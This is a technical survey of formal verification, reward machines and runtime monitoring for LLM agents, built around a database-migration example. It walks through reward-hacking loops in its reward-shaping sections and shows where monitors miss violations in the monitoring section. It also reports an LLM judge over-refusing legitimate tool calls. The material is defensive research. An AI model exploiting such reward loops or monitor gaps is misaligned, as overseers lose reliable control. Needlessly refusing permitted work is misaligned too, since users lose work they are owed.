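Their system extends CaMeL, Google DeepMind's defence against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the agent will read. In CaMeL, one language model reads the user's request and writes the whole plan as a short program in restricted Python. A second model, which has no access to tools, reads untrusted text and extracts values from it, such as an email address. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and applies security policies at every tool call. Each policy check covers only one call, so a policy can't require that a ticket the agent opens now be closed later.

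CaMeLoT checks the program before the interpreter runs it. It converts the code into a state machine with a state for each tool call, a branch for each "if", and a free choice to repeat or exit at the end of each loop. It labels each state with the tool in use, the tools already called on that path, and whether each argument comes from a trusted source. The model checker nuXmv then tests the machine against CTL formulas. If the machine violates a formula, CaMeLoT describes the counterexample in plain language and prompts the first model to repair the program, up to a fixed number of attempts.

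Some of the formulas are security policies that people wrote in advance, and others come from the request. For the latter, the language model reads the request and a list of tools, then proposes obligations from a fixed set of ten types. Ordinary code rejects any obligation that mentions an unknown tool and compiles the rest into CTL formulas, so the model never writes CTL itself. The table shows five of the types, with examples for the database.

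| Type | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| All-path existence | AF(call_a) | every path reaches the deletion |
| Precedence | AG(call_b → a_called) | delete only after a check |
| Response | AG(call_a → AF call_b) | every copy leads to a check |
| Enabled reachability | AG(call_a → EF call_b) | after a check, deletion is still possible |
| Side-effect allowlist | AG ¬(a call to any other tool) | change things only by copying and deleting |

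Whether a faulty plan passes depends on the obligation it is tested against. The faulty plan from the worked example passes "delete only after a check", because the agent checks the first copy on every path, but fails "every copy leads to a check", because nobody checks the second copy.

Enabled reachability is meant for conditional requests. In one of the paper's banking examples, the user asks the agent to look through recent transactions and change the password if something looks suspicious. The compiled formula requires that a password change remain possible after the agent reads the transactions. A plan that ends after reading the transactions violates this formula, even though it does nothing dangerous and so breaks no security policy.

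Nikolaou and colleagues tested the extraction with Claude Haiku 4.5 on the 97 user tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools. For 85 of them, the obligations named exactly the state-changing tools the task requires. The total rises to 88 if correct treatment of conditional actions is counted. They then wrote 20 pairs of plans by hand, each with one correct plan and one faulty plan. The extracted formulas accepted all the correct plans and rejected all the faulty ones.

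They also had four models write CTL directly, to see whether the fixed types were necessary. They checked these formulas only for correct syntax and vocabulary. GPT-4.1 nano got just 28% right (182 of 655), often failing because it invented names, while Claude Haiku 4.5 got 493 of 494 right. This suggests that newer models need little help from the fixed types to write valid formulas. The types may still help a person review the requirements, because there are only ten patterns to learn.

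A separate experiment ran CaMeL and CaMeLoT on the same 97 tasks, using only the security policies. In 22 of them, both systems allowed a plan that didn't do what the user had asked. Obligations from the request should catch these failures, but the enforcement test used the hand-written pairs, so it doesn't show how many of the 22 those obligations would have caught. The 97-task experiment doesn't show how often a counterexample leads to a better plan, because the researchers switched repair off except for code that CaMeLoT couldn't process.

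The two systems had the same outcome on 59 of the other 75 tasks. Nine tasks succeeded only under CaMeLoT, mostly because CaMeL used information that exists only at run time, such as who can read a file, to block plans. Seven succeeded only under CaMeL. CaMeLoT treats any value of uncertain origin as untrusted, which can block safe plans.

CaMeLoT ignores the conditions on branches and treats an "if" as a free choice between two paths, which is a more serious weakness for checking decompositions. A plan that changes the password only when *nothing* looks suspicious therefore also satisfies the banking formula. Similarly, an agent that deletes the original when the check fails would satisfy "after a check, deletion is still possible."

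CaMeLoT also treats tools as black boxes, so its formulas can require the plan to call the copying tool but can't require the copy to be intact. *Soteria* (2026) gives each tool a contract with a precondition and a postcondition. Before execution, the verifier Dafny checks whether the plan meets every precondition, whether it can get stuck partway, and whether every possible run obeys the policies. If the deletion tool had the precondition "the latest copy passed its check", Dafny would reject the faulty database plan.

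The check covers only the obligations that the language model proposes. If the model omits one, no later stage will detect the omission. The extractor isn't given the plan, so it can't copy the plan's mistakes, but it can still misinterpret the request in the same way as the planner.

### Planning directly from the formula

An agent could also skip the separate check and compute its plan from the formula. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (Quartey, 2026) describes LIMP, which does this for a mobile robot. A language model translates an instruction into LTL, and vision-language models find the objects mentioned in the instruction in images the robot has already taken. LIMP then compiles the formula into an automaton and chooses a path from the start state to an accepting one. Each transition on this path gives the robot a region to reach and regions to avoid, or an object to pick up or put down.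 If the instruction is to stay away from a red chair, the route planner treats the area around the chair as an obstacle.

A plan made this way is correct by construction, but Quartey points out that it is correct only relative to the specification, the grounding and the model of actions. The formula can be wrong. For "go to the kitchen, then the fridge", the translation F(kitchen ∧ F fridge) allows the robot to visit the fridge first, as long as it returns to the fridge after the kitchen. The robot can also identify the wrong chair or drop an object.

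Quartey and three colleagues tested LIMP on 150 instructions in five real environments. They compared it with two systems in which a language model writes the subgoals or the control code directly, and all three used the same version of GPT-4. The table shows the share of plans that met every constraint in the instruction.

| Kind of instruction | LIMP | Subgoals (NLMap-SayCan) | Code (Code-as-Policies) |
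|---|---|---|---|
| Simple phrasing | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Detailed object descriptions | 79% | 75% | 46% |
| Complex or indirect language | 76% | 96% | 68% |
| Complex order and avoidance | 65% | 35% | 38% |
| The same, with spatial descriptions | 79% | 38% | 38% |

LIMP had a large advantage when an instruction contained ordering and avoidance, which temporal logic expresses well. It did worse than the subgoal planner on indirect requests, where the difficulty is working out what the person wants. In one example, a user mentions liking fruit and asks the robot to put something suitable on the yellow sofa. LIMP scored 65% on complex ordering, so about a third of the plans were wrong even though the planner followed LIMP's formulas.

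These scores don't include help from people. LIMP can show the user its interpretation through a 3D view of the objects it found and English statements derived from the automaton. The user can then correct the translation before the robot moves. LIMP assumes that nothing in the environment changes and that the robot already has the skills it needs.

Planning from Φ wouldn't necessarily give the administrator a better migration. If copying always works in the action model, the shortest plan is to copy the data and delete the original without checking the copy. If copying can fail in the action model, the planner will find that no plan guarantees Φ. When Φ is used only to check the agent's plan, the plan comes from a language model and reflects how people usually move databases, which tends to include checking the copy before deleting the original.

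### Long plans and changing plans

The plan for migrating one database has nine states. Ten such migrations running in parallel could have up to 9^10 (about 3.5 billion) combinations of states. Dantas and colleagues found that existing verified systems handle plans of 5 to 30 actions, and that none of the studies they reviewed applied model checking to realistic tasks with hundreds of actions.

The main obstacle is tracking facts about the world, because *m* independent facts have 2^m combinations. CaMeLoT avoids most of this growth by leaving those facts out, so it can't tell a good copy from a bad one. The number of steps is less of an obstacle. Dantas and colleagues describe one tool, AgentProof, that checks fixed workflow graphs of up to 5,000 nodes in under a second.

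A checker can instead verify a plan in pieces. *Soteria* treats a sub-plan as a single tool call and uses only its contract when it verifies the larger plan. Each of the ten migrations could have the contract "afterwards, an intact copy exists on at least one server", and the checker would verify each migration once. This works if the contracts cover everything the migrations share. Otherwise, two migrations that each need the last 500 gigabytes on the new server could both pass when checked alone.

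Many agents never have a complete plan to check, because they choose each action after seeing the result of the one before. Such an agent can submit its remaining plan for a new check whenever that plan changes. The checker then has to continue from the automaton's current state. Suppose the agent has lost the database and an engineer has restored it from tape. A checker that restarted the automaton would begin in *working* and might approve the rest of the plan, although the run has already violated G(o ∨ n).

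Repeated checks also lead to repeated repairs, and calling a language model for each repair takes a lot of computation. *GAVEL* (2026), a planner for household robots, simulates each plan on a graph of the objects in the scene and makes simple repairs without the language model. If the robot is about to take something out of a closed cupboard, the action model implies that the robot must first go to the cupboard and open it. GAVEL returns a failure to the language model only when it can't derive a repair from the action model.

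Checking a plan doesn't help if the model of the world is wrong. The nine states don't include the cleanup job that emptied the temporary folder, so a checker would approve a plan in which that job deletes the data. *OPINE-World* (2026), a system that learns the rules of unfamiliar game environments, compares every observed result with its model's prediction. When they differ, it abandons the rest of the plan and uses the observation to correct the model. A migration agent could do the same by checking the new copy again just before it deletes the original, since correcting the model after the deletion wouldn't recover the data.

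## Reward machines as the training signal

An administrator with hundreds of databases to move might train an agent on simulated migrations before trusting it with a real one, using a reward machine to calculate the reward for each run. The agent learns to repeat whatever gets the most reward, so any mismatch between the reward machine and the administrator's goal becomes part of the agent's behavior.

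### Rewards that depend on history

Most reinforcement learning algorithms assume that the environment is a Markov decision process, in which the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and the agent's action. Q-learning, one of the simplest, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for every state s and action a of the total reward the agent will collect if it takes a in s and acts as well as it can afterwards. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, often 0.99, so later rewards count for less. After an action that brings reward r and leads to state s′, the algorithm moves Q(s, a) a little towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where max Q(s′, a′) is the highest estimate for any action a′ in s′.

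Suppose the administrator wants the agent to keep the old copy until a check of the new one succeeds, and the state s describes only what is on the two disks. When both disks hold a copy, the agent should delete the original only after a successful check. But the disks look the same before and after the check, so Q-learning learns a single value for deleting when there are two copies, which averages the successes and the failures. An agent that always picks the action with the highest value will do the same thing every time it sees two copies, so it will either delete the original without checking the new copy or keep checking forever.

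The agent could instead base its choice on everything that has happened so far, but then almost every situation would be new to it. It only needs to remember whether a check has succeeded.

### The product of environment and machine

A reward machine can store that fact. The one below has three working states (*start*, *copied* and *checked*) and two final states (*done* and *failed*), which end the episode.

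| From | What happens | To | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| *start* | an intact copy appears on the new server | *copied* | 0 |
| *copied* | a check succeeds | *checked* | 0 |
| *copied* or *checked* | the new copy disappears and the original remains | *start* | 0 |
| *checked* | the original goes and the new copy remains | *done* | 1 |
| *start* or *copied* | the original goes | *failed* | −10 |
| *checked* | both copies go | *failed* | −10 |

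In every other case the machine stays in its current state and gives no reward. The rejecting state, *Failed*, covers data loss and any deletion made before a successful check, even if the new copy turned out to be good.

Toro Icarte and colleagues have the agent choose its action from the pair (s, u), where u is the machine's current state. The environment updates s, and the labels update u. The next pair and the reward then depend only on the current pair and the action, so the combination, called the product, is an ordinary Markov decision process. Q-learning stores separate values for deleting in (two copies, *copied*) and in (two copies, *checked*), so it can learn that the first is a mistake. Any other standard algorithm also works and keeps whatever guarantees it had. The product has more states, up to five times as many here.

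Alechina and Logan state a guarantee for reward machines that, like this one, give reward only at the end. If the machine is derived from an LTLf formula and the formula can be satisfied, every optimal policy (rule for choosing actions) satisfies it. Randomness in the environment complicates this guarantee. *Skill Machines* (Nangue Tasse, Jarvis and colleagues, 2022) assumes a deterministic environment so that the optimal policy is also the one most likely to satisfy the specification.

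A small calculation shows why the assumption is needed. Suppose a simpler machine ignores checks and gives a reward of 1 for a completed move and 0 for lost data, and 99.5% of copies come out intact. Copying and then deleting without a check has an expected return of 0.995 × 0.99, or about 0.985. Checking first, and copying again if the check fails, has an expected return of about 0.980, because the reward comes a step later. The optimal policy therefore skips the check and loses one database in 200. A penalty of 10 for lost data lowers the expected return of skipping the check to about 0.936, which makes checking first the better policy.

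Alechina and Logan's usual penalty of minus infinity would rule out any policy with a chance of failure. But if a disk can always break, every policy, including doing nothing, has a chance of failure, so the learner can't rank them.

### Learning faster from the machine's structure

With Toro Icarte and colleagues' method, counterfactual experiences for reward machines (CRM), the agent can also learn what reward each real step would have earned if the machine had been in each of its other states. If the agent deletes the original before checking, it learns from the real run that this fails, and from the same step that the deletion would have earned a reward of 1 if the machine had been in *checked*.

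CRM learned faster than plain learning on the product in all of the paper's experiments. In one, a simulated cheetah-like robot had to run back and forth between two points. With CRM, the robot completed about nine laps per episode by the end of training. Plain learning was still no better than random after 30 million steps.

They also tried training a separate policy for each transition of the machine, with a higher-level policy to choose among them. Of their methods, this is the closest to assigning subgoals one at a time. It often learned fastest at first but tended to settle on worse behaviour, because each policy reached its own subgoal as quickly as possible, regardless of what came next. The robot ran at full speed to the turning point, overshot it and lost time getting back, completing about six laps. A migration policy trained only to reach *copied* might similarly pick the fastest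 destination, such as a temporary folder that a cleanup job will empty.

### The milestone loop

The database machine gives no reward until the move is complete. An agent that starts by acting at random may almost never copy, check and delete in the right order, so it may train for a long time without receiving a reward. An obvious remedy is to reward progress.

Suppose the machine also pays 0.1 each time it moves from *start* to *copied*. An agent that copies, checks and deletes now earns 0.1 + 0.99² × 1, or about 1.1. But it could also make a copy, remove it, and make it again. The machine returns to *start* whenever the copy disappears, so this loop earns 0.1 every two steps:

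0.1 + 0.1 × 0.99² + 0.1 × 0.99⁴ + … = 0.1 / (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 5.0

The loop is worth more than four times as much as finishing, so the optimal policy never moves the database. This policy doesn't violate the safety half of the goal, because the original stays in place throughout. The final reward would have to be about 5 for finishing to match looping. The result depends heavily on the discount factor. At 0.9 the loop is worth only about 0.53, less than finishing, while at 0.999 it is worth about 50.

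Loops like this have been a known problem since at least the 1990s. In his lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) describes a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles around the starting point. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns of the same problem, using the example of a navigation agent that circles one checkpoint forever.

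### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, the paper that Klassen's slides explain, found a way to pay for progress that leaves the optimal policies unchanged. The designer gives each state a number Φ, called its potential, which says roughly how promising the state is. A move from state u to state u′ then earns an extra

F = γΦ(u′) − Φ(u)

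For the database, let Φ be 0 in *start*, 0.1 in *copied* and *checked*, and 0 in both final states. The loop now looks like this.

| Move | Extra reward | After discounting |
|---|---|---|
| *start* to *copied* | 0.99 × 0.1 − 0 = 0.099 | 0.099 |
| *copied* to *start* | 0.99 × 0 − 0.1 = −0.1 | 0.99 × (−0.1) = −0.099 |

The total is zero, however often the agent repeats it. Finishing is still worth 0.99², or about 0.98, the same as without milestone rewards.

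The same cancellation happens on every run, because each potential appears once with a plus sign, when the agent enters a state, and once with a minus sign, when it leaves. In a run of T steps, everything cancels except γ^T Φ(last state) − Φ(first state). If every final state has potential 0, only −Φ(first state) remains, which no policy can change. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other kind of added reward may make a worse policy optimal.

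Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that shaping has the same effect on learning as starting the Q-values at the potentials. So the designer is giving the agent a first guess about which states are good, and experience can correct that guess.

Because the theorem holds for any potential, a language model can supply one without being very reliable. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) uses a language model to propose subgoals in ordinary English and score how close the agent is to each one. A poor score may slow the agent down, but under the theorem it doesn't change the optimum of the underlying reward. Shaping therefore also preserves any mistake in that reward.

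If a time limit stops the run while the machine is in *copied*, the agent keeps part of that state's potential unless the designer sets the final potential to zero. *HarnessMDP* (2026), which trains a controller for the software around a language model agent, includes this condition in its version of the theorem. Its experiments avoid the issue by rewarding only the quality of the finished task.

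Potentials can't mark a bad ending either, since all final states must have the same potential. Toro Icarte and colleagues compute potentials automatically by treating the reward machine as a small decision problem. In their coffee-delivery task, this gives the agent an immediate bonus of 0.9 or 1.0 for stepping on a decoration, which ends the task in failure. This doesn't change the optimal policy, but early in training the agent is rewarded for failing. For the database, the −10 for data loss therefore has to be part of the machine's own reward. Toro Icarte and colleagues found that shaping helped in grid worlds, except when the agent learned a separate policy for each transition, and didn't help in continuous environments.

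### ARM-FM

In these examples a person designed the machine. Creus Castanyer and colleagues built ARM-FM to have a foundation model (a large general-purpose model such as GPT-4o) do it. The model receives a description of the task and an image of the environment, and writes three things:

- the reward machine, with its states, transitions and rewards;
- a short Python function for each event, which decides whether the event has happened;
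- an instruction in English for each machine state, such as "pick up the blue key".

One copy of the language model generates reward machines and another criticises them, for several rounds. The generator is prompted to write a compact machine that rewards progress often. The critic is prompted to look for missing cases, unreachable states and reward amounts that an agent could exploit. A person can take over as critic in any round.

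A second program turns each English instruction into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar sentences. At every step, the agent chooses an action based on what it observes and the embedding of the machine's current state. "Pick up a blue key" and "pick up a red key" have similar embeddings, so practice at one helps with the other. If the agent received only the state's number, it would have to learn each task from scratch. The agent's total reward is the machine's reward plus the environment's reward for completing the task.

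Creus Castanyer and colleagues tested this with four kinds of environment and several standard learning algorithms, each with three random seeds.

| Environment | Task | With the reward machine | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid, DoorKey | fetch a key, open a door, reach a goal | higher reward at every grid size | lower reward |
| MiniGrid, three harder tasks | move obstacles, open doors in order, find hidden keys | near-perfect reward | no progress |
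| Craftium | gather wood, stone and iron, then mine a diamond in a Minecraft-like world | consistently completes the sequence | minimal progress |
| Meta-World | robot-arm tasks such as placing a puck on a shelf | higher success on most tasks | lower success |
| XLand-MiniGrid | up to ten tasks at once | performance stays high | fails as tasks are added |

The MiniGrid comparison included an agent with a curiosity bonus and a language model that chose the actions itself, and neither solved the three harder tasks. In XLand-MiniGrid, the researchers also tested the embeddings and the machine reward separately. Agents with the embeddings but no machine reward learned little. Agents with the machine reward but no embeddings could learn several tasks but struggled, because they had no information about which subgoal was active.

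Without further training, an agent trained on two tasks also solved a new task whose subgoals resembled those it had practised. A foundation model wrote the reward machine for the new task, so the agent was using skills it had already learned to follow a new decomposition.

In one of the MiniGrid tasks, the agent's success rate on the real task rose sharply only after it had learned to collect all of the reward machine's milestones. In this case the milestones evidently did lead to the goal, which the researchers could see because the environment has its own measure of success.

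### Who checked the machines

Creus Castanyer and colleagues list the human help for each environment. People changed nothing in the machines for DoorKey, for one of the harder MiniGrid tasks or for Craftium, though a person did confirm the DoorKey machine. Elsewhere they stepped in:

- On one key-and-door task, the machine ignored the possibility that the agent might drop the key. A person pointed this out, and the model added a transition back.
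- The machine for the task with hidden keys rewarded too few events. A person suggested paying for entering new rooms.
- On Meta-World, agents learned to grasp the object and then not move it to its destination. A person changed the reward amounts but not the events.

For XLand-MiniGrid, the researchers had several open-weight language models write reward machines for 1,000 tasks, then used another model, Qwen3-30B, to judge whether the machines were correct. It rated the larger models' machines higher, especially those of Qwen3-32B. Qwen3-30B wrote none of the machines, but it belongs to the same family as Qwen3-32B and may miss some of the errors that model makes.

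Nobody ran a solver on the machines, but the paper proves that an optimal policy for the combined reward is optimal for the original task under two conditions. No cycle in the machine may have a positive total reward, and the final reward must exceed whatever an agent can collect without finishing. Creus Castanyer and colleagues say that all their machines meet the first condition. In DoorKey, for instance, the reward is 0.2 for picking up the key and −0.2 for losing it, which adds up to zero without discounting. With discounting at γ = 0.99, repeating the cycle forever is worth about 0.1, but an agent does better by keeping the key.

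The Meta-World machine, as printed in the paper, violates the first condition. It gives a reward of 0.20 for getting near the object and 0.40 for grasping it, while letting go subtracts 0.40 and returns the machine to the start. Repeating this loop therefore gains 0.20 per round, even if the hand stays near the object. If every event took one step, the loop would be worth about 6.9 at γ = 0.99, compared with about 2.8 in machine rewards for finishing. A real grasp takes longer, which makes the loop worth much less, so it may never have affected training. A penalty of 0.60 for letting go would remove the gain, apart from a small effect of discounting.

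A critic whose instructions mention reward hacking missed this loop, and so did a person who had adjusted the reward amounts in the same machine. A short program could have found it by adding up the rewards around each cycle of the five-state machine. The same program could have flagged the printed Craftium machine, which attaches all four of its rewards to the move from the first state to the second. Read literally, it rewards the agent for wood and never for stone, iron or the diamond. The agent did learn the whole sequence, so this is probably an error in the printed version.

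### A solver in place of the critic

Potteiger, Samaddar and colleagues use a solver in *Reward Shaping and Action Masking for Compositional Tasks using Behavior Trees*. Their reward comes from a behaviour tree, a control structure common in robotics and games. At each step, the tree goes through the subtasks in order and stops at the first one that isn't complete. GPT-5 lists the subtasks and writes two formulas for each, one that is true when the subtask is complete and one that is true when the agent is near the relevant object. The agent receives a reward when a formula becomes true and a penalty when it becomes false again.

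The tree also restricts which actions the agent may take, a technique called masking. For example, the agent can only turn and move when it is far from a door, and can only turn and operate the door when it is next to it.

The solver, Z3, receives GPT-5's formulas and a model of the environment's rules. Besides running the tests for necessary subtasks and trivial formulas described earlier, Z3 checks whether the agent is always near the object just before completing the subtask, and whether the agent can complete the whole task without undoing a subtask. If a test fails, GPT-5 receives a description of the failure, with a counterexample if there is one, and tries again.

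The Z3 tests caught two mistakes that a reader could easily miss. GPT-5 had defined "the door is open" by the door's recorded state, but the environment stops reporting that state while the agent stands in the doorway, so the subtask would have become incomplete as the agent walked through. The second mistake was that a block could reach its target before the agent counted as being near it, which GPT-5 fixed by widening the distance threshold. Each test took Z3 at most eight minutes.

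The verified trees worked well as rewards. On the hardest of five tasks, agents with the tree and the masks succeeded at least 80% of the time on average, compared with at most 70% for agents without the masks. Agents rewarded only for completing the task almost never succeeded on any of the five.

Potteiger and colleagues also tried rewarding each subtask only once. This stops an agent from repeating subtasks to collect more reward, but an agent that drops a block gets no reward for picking it up again. On one of the robot tasks, agents trained this way almost never succeeded, while agents trained with the full tree succeeded more than 60% of the time.

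The guarantee is narrower than these results may suggest. Z3 examined runs of 25 steps, but training episodes lasted up to 100 steps on the robot tasks and up to 500 in the grid worlds. Its model matches the grid worlds exactly but only approximates the robot's physics. If Z3 ran out of time, the system would treat the formula as correct, although this never happened in the experiments. Z3 also compares the subtasks with a formula for task completion, such as "the agent is at the goal square", but does not check that formula itself.

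Even so, dividing the work between GPT-5 and a solver makes more sense than having a second language model check the first. GPT-5 proposes the formulas, which is hard to automate any other way, and the solver looks for runs that break them, which language models do unreliably. The cycle test that ARM-FM's machines needed would be even easier than the solver's search.

### Learning well and learning the right thing

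The claim that reward machines help an agent learn is easy to confuse with the claim that they keep the agent pursuing the goal a person intended.

There is strong evidence that reward machines help agents learn. Several groups have found this with different algorithms, in grids, simulated robots and three-dimensional worlds, and agents often go from no success to nearly complete success. Agents can also learn to follow machines they haven't seen before. In *Beyond Fixed Tasks*, Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues (2025) trained agents on many combinations of grid rooms and reward machines, then tested them on 150 problems designed by hand. Agents trained on random combinations solved almost none of the problems, because most of the combinations they trained on were impossible. Agents did far better when the training favoured combinations that were solvable but still difficult for them.

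That experiment can't test the second claim, because the reward machine defined the task. An agent that reached the accepting state had succeeded by definition, and there was no separate human goal it could have failed to meet.

Testing the second claim requires comparing the machine with something outside it. Parac and Ardon compared their generated machines with an expert's. Creus Castanyer and colleagues used the environment's success signal, and Potteiger and colleagues used a formula for task completion. Both groups also added the true task reward to the training signal, so the agent never learned the goal from the machine alone. The results show that a generated machine can guide an agent towards a goal that somebody has already specified correctly. They are much weaker evidence about what happens when the machine is the only statement of the goal.

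The Meta-World agents that grasped the object and stopped were trained with a reward machine whose events were sensible, and a person who reviewed the events left them unchanged. The researchers could see that something was wrong because they had a success rate. If they had only had the machine's reward, they would have seen it rise and level off, as it does when training goes well.

In these experiments, the language model wrote the reward, and a much smaller network with no prior knowledge of the task learned to act. A language model agent already knows roughly how people move databases, so it probably needs less help from milestones, but it may also be better at finding a loop like the one in the Meta-World machine. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey of reinforcement learning for language models, warns that every shaping term gives the model something new to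 exploit.

An administrator who trains a migration agent would also need a measure of success separate from the reward. One option is to sample finished simulated migrations and compare every record with the original, using code that plays no part in the reward. This would be too slow to run after every training step, but a few hundred comparisons would show whether the reward was rising because more databases were arriving intact.

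## Monitoring and constraining an agent while it acts

An agent that did well in simulated migrations can still make a mistake on a real one, so an administrator may also want a monitor between the agent and its tools. At each tool call, the monitor advances its automaton by one step and gives a verdict on the run so far.

### Satisfied, violated or undecided

A requirement is *satisfied* if every possible continuation of the run satisfies it, *violated* if no continuation does, and *undecided* otherwise. For the database, let *del* be true at a step where the agent calls the delete command on the original, and let *c* again mean that a check has just succeeded. Take two requirements:

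- (¬del U c) ∨ G ¬del: the agent doesn't delete the original before a check succeeds.
- F del: the agent deletes the original at some point.

Here are the verdicts for an agent that copies the data, checks it, reads some logs and stops.

| Step | What happens | No deletion before a check | Deletion at some point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the agent copies the data | undecided | undecided |
| 2 | the agent checks the copy, successfully | satisfied | undecided |
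| 3 | the agent reads the logs | satisfied | undecided |
| 4 | the agent ends the session | satisfied | violated |

If the agent had tried to delete the original at step 2, the monitor would have added the proposed call to the trace and found that no continuation could satisfy the first requirement. It could then have blocked the call before the tool ran.

The monitor can't enforce the second requirement by refusing a call. At step 3 the agent may still be about to delete the original, and at step 4 there are no more calls to refuse. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) gives the example of a rule that a valid invoice must eventually be paid, which a company obeys whether it pays at once or months later. A monitor can therefore block harmful actions, but it can't make an agent finish a task.

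Existing systems handle these open duties differently. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes ContrAgent, which sends the agent a list of pending duties when the session is about to end and records a failure if the agent still doesn't act. Agent-C, covered below, marks the run as having ended in error. AgentLTL, also covered below, leaves such requirements out of its live checks and scores them afterwards.

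A required action is easier to enforce when it has a deadline. G(copy → X check) requires the next call after a copy to be a check, so ContrAgent can block any other call at that point. The agent can still end the session without checking.

Some monitors also detect a violation later than they could. ContrAgent uses progression and reports a violation when the rewritten formula simplifies to "false". Xiao and colleagues note that this can happen after it has already become impossible for the run to satisfy the formula. For example, G o ∧ F ¬o requires the old copy to always exist and also to disappear eventually. This is contradictory from the start, but a program that simplifies each half separately may not detect the contradiction until the old copy disappears. ContrAgent reduces this risk by searching its rules for conflicts before the run.

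### From refusing a call to replacing it

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which checks a model's calls against rules written by a developer, such as "before showing an order, authenticate the customer". When the model proposes a call, the solver Z3 looks for a continuation of the trace that includes the call and follows the rules. If Z3 doesn't find one, Agent-C discards the call and the model generates another.

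With an open-weight model, Agent-C can discard only the rejected part of the output because it controls how the model generates text. Providers of closed models don't allow that much control, so with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, Agent-C waits for the whole call and prompts the model again if Z3 rejects it. After a set number of failures, it records an error message for the model to see on its next attempt.

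The rules can refer to call arguments and stored data. In the rule about orders, the authenticated customer must own the order. A similar rule could require a successful check of the *same* database that the agent is about to delete. Plain LTL would need a separate proposition for each database.

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a benchmark of 115 retail and 50 airline customer-service tasks. They added 34 adversarial tasks in which the customer asks for something the policy forbids. Across all these tasks, GPT-5 obeyed the rules in 83.7% of runs without Agent-C and 100% with it. They report that task success, which requires obeying the rules as well as finishing the task, rose from 66.1% to 70.6%.

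The results for the two domains are somewhat lower. GPT-5's success rate rose from 71.0% to 73.6% in retail and from 38.0% to 42.8% in airline, or from about 61% to 64% on average over the 165 ordinary tasks. Either way, the rules didn't reduce success. The success rate of Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, rose much more, from 11.3% to 42.1% in retail.

The 100% follows from the design, since a call that breaks a rule never reaches a tool. It doesn't show that the rules express the policy correctly. Kamath and colleagues also assume that no other process changes the data the tools use. The cleanup job in the database example breaks this assumption. If the job removed the new copy just after a successful check, Agent-C could still allow the deletion.

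A program can also choose the replacement itself. Rodríguez and Sánchez do this in *SafeTap* for a simulated four-legged robot that a language model steers. If the model outputs a speed command of 5 on slippery ground, where the limit is 3, a component called a shield substitutes one within the limit. Another program builds the shield in advance from temporal-logic rules by treating the task as a game between the robot and its surroundings. The shield always has a safe command available as long as the terrain's behavior stays within stated bounds.

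This is a stronger guarantee than Agent-C's, which only requires that *some* continuation obey the rules. Suppose a disk failure could destroy one copy of the database at any time, but never both. A check like Agent-C's would let the agent delete the original, because the remaining copy might survive. A shield for G(o ∨ n) would always block the deletion, since a disk failure could then destroy the only copy. This would keep the data safe but prevent the migration from ever finishing.

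### Rules about order, history and counts

A guard that checks each call separately can block a dangerous command, but many violations consist entirely of calls that would be acceptable in a different order or if made a different number of times. Xiao and colleagues constructed four runs with violations of this kind, and ContrAgent caught all four. Three of their rules have close equivalents for the database.

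| Depends on | Rule in the paper | Equivalent for the database |
|---|---|---|
| Order | refund only after a policy check | delete the original only after a check |
| History | after a money-laundering check, never change the file | after the check, never write to the new copy |
| Count | at most two transfers | at most two attempts to copy |

A finite-state automaton can't count indefinitely, so ContrAgent keeps the counts separately. At each step it compares a count with its limit and passes only the result, true or false, to the automaton.

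ContrAgent expresses its rules as contracts, each with an assumption about the environment and a guarantee about the agent's behavior. An administrator could write a contract that assumes an intact copy on the new server will stay intact. If a tool result later shows that the copy is gone, ContrAgent attributes the failure to the environment, not the agent. This helps with diagnosis, but it also means the agent can then delete the original without breaking the contract. A rule that must hold in all circumstances therefore needs a contract with no assumption.

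Xiao and colleagues compared ContrAgent with other ways of enforcing the same rules on SOPBench, a benchmark of written procedures in seven areas such as banking and healthcare. They used gemini-2.5-flash as the agent throughout and tested 40 tasks in each area. The procedures allowed some tasks and required the agent to refuse others.

| Method | Allowed tasks completed | Forbidden tasks refused | Extra time per task |
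|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 91% | 32% | none |
| Rules in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
| A second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

The second language model refused so many legitimate calls that the agent completed only a quarter of the allowed tasks. Putting the rules in the prompt worked well for short procedures, but with ten or more constraints the agent completed only 18% of the allowed tasks. ContrAgent's refusal rate stayed at 98% with a weaker agent, although that agent completed fewer of the allowed tasks (68%).

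Experiments by Alamdari and colleagues suggest one reason language models make poor judges here. Models judged a pattern less accurately when its events were further apart, and when there were more rules or propositions to follow. Alamdari and colleagues therefore use a language model only to label events, and use the formula to track the pattern. Small models used this way did as well as or better than the strongest models judging alone. The system can also estimate the risk of a future violation, for instance by sampling possible continuations of the run, and change the agent's input or output before the violation happens.

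A monitor can't enforce a rule that nobody wrote. When Xiao and colleagues replayed recorded runs from SOPBench, their contracts detected only about 75% of the unsafe ones. Correcting the most influential label raised the detection rate by 0.3 percentage points, so almost all the misses came from requirements that the contracts didn't cover.

### The agent's response to a block

Whether a refusal helps depends on what the agent does next. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) compared two ways of enforcing the same rules on seven models. The tasks were artificial procedures with loops and branches, carried out with simple arithmetic tools. Compliance was the weighted share of rules that a run satisfied, from 0 to 1.

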